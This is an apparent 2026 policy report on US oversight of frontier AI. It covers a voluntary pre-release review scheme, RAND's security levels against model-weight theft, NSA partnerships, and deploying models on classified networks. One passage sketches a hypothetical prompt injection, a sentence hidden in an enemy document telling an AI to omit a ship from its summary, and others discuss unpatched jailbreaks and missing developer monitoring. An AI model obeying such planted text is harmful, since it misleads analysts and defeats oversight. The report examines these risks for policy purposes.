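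The second half of this proposal, publishing the criteria, looks easier and more useful. The research centres could catch technical errors, but they work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be less able to resist a department that wanted a particular answer. Published criteria would let a rejected company, a journalist or a member of Congress ask why a less suitable competitor was chosen.

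There are sound reasons for keeping the benchmark and the list of partners secret. Developers could train a model to score just below a known threshold, much as models overfit to public tests. The test questions may also draw on what the NSA knows about breaking into networks. A list of partners would show thieves whom to target for access to a model they can't otherwise get. These reasons apply much less to the rules on who is eligible.

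Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, suggests that officials could keep the tests secret but publish a computing or capability level at which a developer should expect a review. The idea is based on export controls for computer chips, where the government uses public measures such as processor speed as a first screen. Publishing the level would especially help smaller companies, which weren't at the August briefing and can't tell whether the scheme applies to them.

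Regulation in other fields is usually more open. An earlier Tech Policy Press article compares the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can examine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, and a month later he still hadn't. His administration is willing to publish terms for other voluntary schemes. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that in December the administration announced dates by which companies that signed the White House Accord should hire auditors and set up internal controls.

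### Can a developer refuse?

Clause (c) rules out a licence. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't have created one by executive order anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it. Courts would quickly block an attempt.

The Fable directive shows that the government has other means. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It cites OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) goes further, saying the government vetted the partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green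 light" for a broad launch.

OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, and the think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Both episodes also came before the framework existed, so they are evidence of how this administration treats developers, but only indirect evidence of how the August scheme works.

The legal basis for the directive looks weak. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department has said that potential access alone doesn't count as an export. The department could have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. A developer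 might well win in court, but it would lose its customers for as long as the case took. Anthropic complied on the day the letter arrived.

Large developers have good reason to volunteer. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and most leading developers sell to the government or hope to. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a danger of "weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Officials who help choose partners could favour one bank over its competitor, or leave out a company that had criticised the president. Without published criteria, a company that lost out would struggle to prove why.

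The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a major developer declining a review, releasing a powerful model and suffering no retaliation. Congress could also settle the question by making reviews compulsory, as the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that section 3 rules out licensing but builds the "scaffolding" that a mandatory system would need, above all a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

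## Protecting models and laboratories from theft

A staged release gives defenders a head start only if nobody steals the model in the meantime. A developer can close a customer's account, but it can't switch off a stolen copy running in another country or see what the thief is asking it.

### What a hostile state would want

A model's weights are the obvious target for thieves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, explains that the weights condense nearly everything a developer spends money on. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while the computing power to run a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

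Training methods may be worth even more than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reports that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A stolen method helps a rival with every model it trains afterwards, while stolen weights give it one model that soon goes out of date. Methods are also harder to guard, because researchers know them and may reveal one in a short conversation, whereas weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few servers.

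A spy inside a developer's internal systems could also use unreleased models, read customers' questions, or alter a model that the armed forces rely on. RAND's security levels for model weights deal only with theft, so a laboratory that meets one of them may still be vulnerable to tampering.

### Why a company can hardly stop a state alone

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others involve bribed employees, spies hired onto the staff, armed break-ins or, at the extreme, a military takeover. Companies can handle some defenses themselves, such as keeping software up to date, but they can't repel a military attack.

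States also have far more people and can reuse their tools. An FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Developing a way to break into a popular browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one pays much less to use it again. The company has to keep its model online for customers, so it can't store the weights only on computers with no network connection.

There is little evidence about the most capable attackers, since outsiders rarely learn of their operations. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much more about what criminals can do than about what leading states can. Government help doesn't guarantee safety. RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies.

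### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult; approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
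| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; no personal devices near the equipment |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Sealed-off facilities that block stray signals; government-standard vetting; limits on researchers' travel |

Each level up to SL4 adds to the measures of the level below. The SL5 examples come from RAND's 2026 scale for training methods, which lists them for its top two levels together. Attackers at SL5 may have "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art", according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed set of requirements for AI data centres.

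The SL4 limit on outgoing data makes stealing model weights slower. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, it would take about 18 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing. The slower connection could still carry 1.25 million characters of text a second, enough to answer several thousand customers at once. Because the limit is in the hardware, an intruder who takes over the software can't remove it. The limit doesn't protect secrets that are small enough to send quickly, such as a training method that fits on one page.

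### Where developers stand

Outsiders can't reliably place any developer on the scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that the companies' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. A laboratory that allows this falls short of SL2, though the speaker expected the practice to decline.

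In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggested that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures in the lower levels of the scale for training methods. They thought companies could probably reach the third level without changing their structure much, but might need government help with the fourth and fifth. They were making an informed guess about the industry as a whole and didn't inspect any particular company.

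OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had accessed Medicare, which is a worrying sign because RAND expects continuous automated monitoring for unusual activity around model weights at SL3 and above. However, OpenAI may monitor its weights much more closely than it monitored those agents.

SL5 still looks distant. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has proposed a national programme to reach it. He also warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will make less well-funded attackers more capable. If he's right, a laboratory that can keep out criminals today may need SL4 measures to stop the same criminals in a few years.

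### The help on offer

In section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI from theft and from distillation, which doesn't require a break-in.

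The memorandum lists six kinds of help that a partnership "may include", so a company can't insist on any of them. It names the agencies jointly, without dividing the work among them. This section therefore infers who supplies each kind of help, and what it costs, from what each agency does.

| Help | Likely supplier | What the company gives up | Nearest public arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | NSA and other intelligence agencies | Details of its networks and past break-ins | Gold Eagle, for software flaws only |
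| Joint red-team exercises (practice attacks) | NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories | A list of its own weaknesses | CAISI's agreements, for testing models |
| Personnel vetting | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Staff privacy and some control over hiring | None apparent |
| Joint security research | NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories | Early designs and some intellectual property | CAISI's agreements, which include research on AI security |
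| Protection of data centres | Pentagon, Energy Department and NSA | Building plans and lists of suppliers | None apparent |
| Support like that given to defence contractors | Pentagon and NSA | Technical data about its network | None apparent for AI developers as such |

Threat intelligence is probably the most worthwhile help an agency can offer a company, because the company can't get it elsewhere and gives up relatively little in return. If the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service could break into a router model the company uses, a cleared security chief could have the routers replaced within days, although she might not be allowed to tell her engineers why.

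A joint exercise with the NSA would let a company's defenders practise against people who know how states attack. But the agency also wants to use the models it would be helping to protect. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agreement should therefore limit what the NSA may do with what it learns inside the company.

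Data centres need protection from physical attack as well as from hackers. They have become more attractive targets in periods of international tension, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes. Many developers rent their computing power, so the cloud provider would also have to agree to any protective measures.

Support like that given to defence contractors would fit well with RAND's scale. SL3 already includes NIST SP 800-171, a security standard the Pentagon uses for contractors handling sensitive information, so a developer at that level would have done much of the preparation.

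Section 4(c) doesn't mention CISA. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was also missing from a White House AI security task force in October.

The partnerships were due by 3 October 2026. The agencies don't appear to have announced any, but the memorandum doesn't require an announcement, and both sides might prefer to keep an agreement quiet. In August Kosiba of the NSA mentioned "a lot of conversations" with frontier companies, but he was talking mainly about access to their models.

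The NSA and developers cooperated publicly in December, when leading AI companies told the agency about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. After consulting the companies, the NSA and two other government bodies judged that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. This shows that companies can get sensitive findings to the NSA quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the NSA is helping them secure their laboratories.

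### Vetting employees

A foreign intelligence service can bribe an employee, threaten her, or get its own candidate hired. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A company can check a CV and call former employers, but only the government can search intelligence files for signs that a candidate has worked for a foreign service.

The memorandum offers help with vetting but doesn't specify how thorough the vetting would be. A quick check against government files would be fairly easy to accept. A full security clearance normally requires American citizenship, which would exclude many of the researchers whom American developers employ. Anthropic's foreign employees experienced something similar under the June directive on Fable. If the government also keeps its reasons for objecting to a candidate secret, the candidate can't answer them and the company can't judge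 whether they're true.

Companies can limit the damage by vetting people according to what they can access. Only a few employees need to be able to copy the weights, so a company could check those employees thoroughly and most researchers more lightly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2. Vetting by access looks like a better starting point than vetting everyone to the same standard, although a determined state would probably still learn some of the methods.

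### High-security computing facilities

Section 4(b) of the memorandum called for a roadmap, due by 3 September, to give national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include new AI facilities with high security requirements and a test range, if Congress provides the money. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the facilities as places to run future AI systems at scale.

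These facilities would protect the copies of models that agencies use. The memorandum doesn't offer companies space there to train their own models, so the developers' copies would presumably stay in commercial data centres. A thief could target whichever copy was less well protected, so developers would still need the help in section 4(c). RAND advises companies that expect to need SL4 or SL5 to start planning their buildings, vetting and supply-chain checks now, even if the work takes years.

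### The Justice Department task force

If a theft succeeds, prosecutors may be able to punish it. Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, and his department announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six functions:

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
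- sorting out overlaps between investigations;
- recommending enforcement priorities;
- acting as the main contact for the Super Intelligence Force;
- taking over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinating the civil lawsuits that the department brings;
- drafting guidance on prosecutions and companies' compliance, and advising on new laws.

If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI case and again before they file charges or settle. They can skip this in an emergency, such as when they might lose evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

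Better coordination should help most when the thief is an employee or a criminal within reach of American courts, since an intelligence officer who never leaves Beijing has little to fear from an indictment. Developers may also be wary of reporting thefts. Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, said the department would press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave, so a developer that reports a theft might be giving evidence of its weak controls to the department that assesses them.

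### Slower research and closer ties to the state

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at the top two levels to change how a company works. The main measure is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information needed for their part of a project. A researcher may then spend a month on a problem that a colleague has already solved. A developer that accepts these limits alone could also fall behind a less careful competitor, which is a good argument for common requirements or public funding.

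Accepting help would also give the government more influence over the company. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many see this rule as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon might therefore depend on a temporary exception to receive warnings about spies. An agreement on security help that was independent of sales would reduce that risk.

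### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Critics can argue that strong security also hides a company's conduct. If only a small team knows that a model failed a safety test, few people can object or tell anyone outside. Logs of who opened which file help catch spies, but they can also identify whistleblowers. An employee who learns classified information from an agency could go to prison for disclosing it. The company can also cite security to refuse awkward questions.

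The usual reply is that to judge a company, the public needs test results, incident reports and the rules on who may use a model, not the weights or training methods. A company can publish most of this information without helping a thief. UK AISI's report on Mythos is a good example. Weak security wouldn't make companies more open, since a spy who steals a model is unlikely to publish what he learns about its maker.

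That reply is convincing for weights but less so for training methods, because outsiders may need to know how a company trained a model to understand why it behaves badly. Compartmentalisation also leaves fewer insiders who can see the whole problem. A few cleared inspectors with access to every compartment would help, as long as employees could speak to them without a manager's permission. The agencies could also publish the general terms of their partnerships under section 4(c) while keeping secret any weaknesses they find.

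## Installing models on classified networks

Before a model can work on classified material, agency staff have to find computers to run a copy of it, get the system approved, bring in the weights and connect the model to their files. After that, the developer usually can't see what the model is doing.

### What the Pentagon has bought so far

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military, intelligence and office work. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each contract. Newsday reported that it later cancelled Anthropic's contract after a dispute with the company over permitted uses.

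The department's general-purpose platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The platform had 1.3 million users by May 2026 and 1.7 million by the end of June, out of more than 3 million people who could use it. The department still reported "more than 1.7 million" at the end of August, so either growth had slowed or the department had not updated the figure.

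Many of those users can't be using it much. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department), reports "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. If that means 20 million, the average user sent about three a month. Even at 90 million, the average would be only about 14 a month.

GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. For classified work, the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May 2026 with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The outlet's article, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), also noted that the department gave no prices and no dates for when the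 models would be available. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter mainly for their data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) pointed out that Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, had not yet publicly released a model.

Anthropic's Claude was on classified networks before most of these models, and the Pentagon has spent much of 2026 removing it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had designated the company a supply-chain risk about six months earlier. Michael thought relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any developer can fall behind.

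### Choosing a host

A naval intelligence office that wants a commercial model to summarise secret reports about foreign ports, for example, could rent space in a cloud provider's classified data centre, use a contractor's platform that already runs on secret networks, or buy its own computers. Anthropic supplied Claude to agencies through Amazon Web Services and the data company Palantir, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Military staff used Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and battlefield data.

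The agency chooses the host, which is responsible for the machines and the building. The choice of host can rule out a model. When OpenAI agreed to a classified deployment in February 2026, it would run its models only in a cloud, but they weren't yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, as Engadget noted in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

Capacity can also run out, because the naval office has only the chips on the classified side, while a commercial service can use chips in another data centre when demand jumps. In a crisis, every other office will want to use the classified chips too.

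### Security authorisation

The Pentagon sorts cloud systems into impact levels, which its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) oversees. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified information, and GenAI.mil's models are approved for it. Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The naval office therefore can't paste its port reports into GenAI.mil, even if the same model is approved for secret work elsewhere.

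A senior official in the organisation running the system accepts the remaining security risk by signing an "authority to operate". DISA and the NSA take part in the security testing for GenAI.mil, according to a former defence official cited in Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). The Committee on National Security Systems oversees security on classified networks across the government. Trump re-established it in a memorandum of 12 June 2026, which also strengthened the NSA director's role, MeriTalk reported.

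Authorisation mostly concerns keeping information secret and intruders out. It doesn't show that the model is accurate, for example that it can tell a frigate from a destroyer, though a busy commander might assume it does.

Installing a model can also be slow. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would soon join GenAI.mil. In June OpenAI planned to launch it there in July, but it arrived on 31 August. Contract talks may explain part of the delay, which occurred even though the platform is unclassified. The Pentagon is now testing AI agents that do some of the authorisation paperwork (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). This could save weeks of writing, provided the official who signs still reads the evidence and not just a summary of it.

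### Moving the weights

The developer prepares an encrypted copy of the model, and the agency's security staff move it onto the classified network, either on approved drives or through a link that only lets data in. They compare a hash of the files with one from the developer to check that nothing changed on the way.

A matching hash proves only that the copy matches the original. If somebody tampered with the weights at the developer's office, the tampered version will still pass. Staff may also install the wrong version, and the results of earlier tests may not apply to it. Until staff wipe the drive, it holds another copy that a thief could steal.

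### Adapting the model

Commercial models may refuse requests that are routine in intelligence work. An analyst might need a summary of a captured bomb-making manual, or of a document marked secret that the model treats as a leak. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are meant to understand defence documents better and be more proficient in important languages. A person familiar with the models told Nextgov/FCW that they could work in top-secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

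The developer makes these changes, using what the agency tells it about its work. Anthropic says the Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models. The agency has reason to test them again, because training a model to refuse less in one area may make it more compliant in another. The naval office would want to know that the model will summarise a report on smuggling but still won't help an employee plan a smuggling operation.

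OpenAI takes a different view in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which criticises other developers for reducing their safeguards in national security work and relying mainly on rules about use. OpenAI promised not to supply models with the "guardrails off". Neither company has published a comparison of how often its models wrongly refuse analysts' requests, so it's hard to tell how much OpenAI's stricter approach hinders users.

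A model trained on an agency's classified documents can reproduce text from them, so the agency would probably have to treat the model's weights as classified too. The developer couldn't then take the weights back to its ordinary offices to find out why something went wrong.

### Connecting data and tools

A model can't answer questions about last night's port report unless someone connects it to the files. Usually the software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The documents' owners decide who may read them, and the system's operators have to enforce those decisions. If the software searches every file in the office, the model may answer an analyst's question using a report that only her colleague is allowed to read.

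Combining documents may also create a secret that none of them contained. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An organisation connects a model to separate data on maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments, then asks which units will have trouble in the next 60 days. The answer would be a list of military weaknesses. An agency therefore has to consider how sensitive both the model's sources and its answers are.

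On GenAI.mil, Gemini can check its answers against Google Search, which the War Department credited with "dramatically" reducing invented answers. A secret network has no live connection to Google, so the naval office would need its own reference library and someone to keep it up to date. Some service members, however, worried that search results could make the answers less reliable, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

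Intelligence agencies also read a lot of material written by their enemies. A foreign service could hide a sentence in a document telling any AI that reads it to leave a certain ship out of its summary. The model may follow the instruction, because it can't always distinguish its user's instructions from text it was asked to summarise. The damage is limited if the model can only draft a summary, but it could be much worse if the model can also send messages or change a database.

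But a model with too few connections is less useful. One official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. GenAI.mil couldn't work inside the official's inbox or connect to other programs. The official also complained of being unable to build agents on the platform, though the Pentagon counts more than 100,000 custom agents there. Many of those are presumably chatbots with saved instructions, which can't do much outside the chat window.

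### Training users

The Pentagon offers free courses on GenAI.mil, and NSPM-11 directed the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to create a curriculum on AI's uses and limitations. Users also need to know their local rules. For example, the Navy allows sensitive unclassified information on GenAI.mil but prohibits personal and health information, and someone pasting in a long spreadsheet could easily miss that distinction.

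Managers can undo good training. An official told Vincent about turning away staff who bring in work they haven't yet run through AI. The rule makes people practise, but it also pressures them to use a model where it doesn't help. A course for the naval office should include some convincing but wrong summaries, so analysts learn what the model's mistakes look like.

### When the developer can't see what happens

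On its commercial service, a developer can spot a new jailbreak in its logs and change a filter for every customer the same day. On an isolated network, this monitoring and filtering doesn't work unless someone rebuilds it there. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, had written in an earlier filing that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology" (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026)). Anthropic had a strong interest in arguing this, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military operations, but its description fits how isolated networks work. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* points out that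 the same isolation makes it harder for a developer to correct bugs and harmful behaviour.

The agency has to find model errors and misuse itself, because a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI won't learn of them from the logs. For example, the naval office's model might consistently confuse two ports with similar names, or an employee might use it to look up an ex-husband. The agency's security staff know how to look for strange network traffic but may have little experience of how models fail.

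OpenAI says it can keep its own safeguards running. Under its February agreement, it operates and updates the filters in the classified cloud, with security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers involved. This should be better than leaving the agency to manage alone. But the network is still cut off from OpenAI's main offices, so the arrangement depends on how many cleared people OpenAI sends and what they are allowed to see. OpenAI's public account doesn't cover who receives an alert or how quickly a new filter reaches the network. NSPM-11 also requires that a company be unable to make material changes to a system without the government's approval, and a stricter filter might count as such a change.

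Agencies can tell a developer about a problem without handing over secrets. An analyst could replace the real ports in a question with invented ones, check that the model still makes the mistake, and send the developer the rewritten question. The NNSA did something similar when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs instead of its nuclear secrets. The rewriting takes work, though, and a few failures will disappear when the details change.

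Each update then repeats much of this process. Staff bring in the new weights, check them, get approval if the change requires it, and rerun the old test questions, because a model that is better overall can still be worse at some tasks. They should keep the previous version in case they need to go back to it. If an agency updates twice a year while the developer fixes its public model every week, a published jailbreak could work on the classified network for months. Outsiders can't reach that network to try it, but a dishonest employee could, or the jailbreak could be hidden in a document the model reads.

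### How many wrong answers get through

Human review is the usual answer to these risks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that people check all the work of the command's AI agents and decide step by step what the agents may do alone (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). How well human review works depends on how much people can check and how many mistakes they notice.

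Suppose a model on a secret network answers 10,000 queries a day and gets 5 per cent of them, or 500, wrong. Reviewers spend three minutes on each answer and catch 80 per cent of the mistakes before the answers go to analysts. All of these numbers are assumptions.

| Answers reviewed | Wrong answers reaching analysts each day | Reviewers' time each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | None |
| A random tenth | 460 | 50 hours |
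| Half | 300 | 250 hours |
| All, by one person | 100 | 500 hours |
| All, by two people independently | 20 | 1,000 hours |

Checking a random tenth of the answers gives managers an estimate of the error rate but barely helps the analysts. Checking every answer once takes more than 60 people working full time and still misses 100 wrong answers.

Sorting the queries by what depends on them would be better. If the answers to 1,000 of the 10,000 queries feed into serious decisions, such as where to send a ship, about 50 of those answers will be wrong. Two independent reviews of each of the 1,000 answers would take 100 hours in total and miss about two of the wrong ones. The other 450 wrong answers would reach analysts unchecked, so the sorting has to be accurate.

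The last row of the table is probably optimistic, because two reviewers are likely to miss the same mistakes, the ones that sound right. If the second reviewer catches only half of what the first missed, 50 wrong answers get through instead of 20.

A more accurate model helps less than one might expect if reviewers become less attentive. Suppose a model produces 10,000 answers, each reviewed once. At a 5 per cent error rate, it makes 500 errors, and reviewers who catch 80 per cent of them let 100 reach analysts. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the model makes only 100 errors, but reviewers who now rarely see a mistake might catch only half of them. The number reaching analysts then falls only by half, to 50, even though the model makes a fifth as many errors. A manager can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by adding known errors to the queue.

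GenAI.mil is much bigger than this example. It handled 20 million prompts in five months, or about 130,000 a day. A 5 per cent error rate would mean 6,500 wrong answers a day, though most would probably be harmless. Nobody could have reviewed every answer centrally, so users have to check the answers they get.

### What NSPM-11 adds

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to change their purchasing rules so they can quickly bring in the best models from several suppliers. The aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their staff. Having several models also gives an agency a fallback, and when two models disagree, an analyst knows to look more closely. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers train them on much of the same text.

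By the same date, the agencies were supposed to start sharing models and data across their separate networks for tasks they have in common. If the naval office has a model that works well on port reports, the Coast Guard's intelligence staff might not need to adapt their own. Sharing a model could also spread its hidden flaws, so the receiving agency should get the test results along with the model.

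The memorandum also called for a test range and for standard methods of test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. A model may pass the first check and fail the second. For example, the naval office's model might summarise 95 per cent of test reports correctly, as the contract requires, but be useless because it always leaves out the date a ship sailed. Tests before public release can't show whether a model will meet an agency's needs, because they take place before the agency adapts the model and connects it to its own files.

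These tests matter more because the memorandum dropped the several layers of pre-deployment review that Biden's version required, as Small Wars Journal noted. The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit the methods to the White House, for publication "where appropriate". The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026), so suppliers may learn what the tests require before the public does.

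### Evidence from models in use

There is little published evidence of how accurate these models are in military or intelligence work. Most of the public claims are about speed, and they come from the people running the programmes:

- The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers. The department told Congress that this normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.
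- The head of the Pentagon's GenAI task force said that an agent cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15.
- Another of the task force's agents cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

Savings this large are unlikely to be entirely made up, but the accounts don't include error rates or the time people spent correcting the results. Michael's comparison of models is even less formal. He said that military users of Maven liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He said this while defending the decision to remove Claude, and he didn't mention which model gave correct answers most often.

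Warren complained in July that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its testing or safeguards, and that it measured success by how much people used the tools. She asked how the department checks AI-generated targeting information and what tests it uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models.

The Pentagon could answer the second question without revealing much. An agency has years of intelligence questions whose answers it now knows. It could give these to each model with only the documents available when each question was asked. Analysts could then mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the agency could publish the percentage that were wrong.

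## Agreeing what the government may do with a model

A model that can summarise port reports may also be able to pick targets or track citizens, so a contract has to settle which uses it allows. It also has to settle who can change the model or switch it off once an agency depends on it. A company can restrict how its model is used without having any control over the system. Anthropic's terms banned two military uses of Claude, but the company couldn't see or reach the copies on classified networks. A company that runs a model for an agency from its own data centre could cut the agency off, even if the contract allowed every lawful use.

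### Four kinds of clause

An agency that has lawfully bought records of where Americans' phones have been might want a model to list everyone who attended a demonstration. Whether it may use the model this way depends on the contract.

| Clause | What happens to the request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A list of banned uses | The company can object if the list bans mass surveillance, but the agency may say that one demonstration isn't "mass" | The company may never hear about it |
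| "All lawful purposes" | The agency's own lawyers decide | The limits move whenever the law, or the lawyers' reading of it, changes |
| Technical limits in the model or its filters | The model may refuse, whatever the lawyers think | It may also refuse to trace a kidnapped child |
| A duty to consult | The agency has to ask the company first, or tell it afterwards | Asking takes time, and the company needs cleared staff to hear the details |

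Most real contracts would combine several of these. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users were mainly a list of permitted and banned uses. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Software in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but it couldn't block anything. Anthropic couldn't read the scores, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone admitted it or leaked it.

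### How the dispute began

For more than a year the two limits caused no trouble. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and while the limits were in force the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

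From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to compromise.

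Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats seemed contradictory, since one treated the company as too dangerous to use and the other as essential. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

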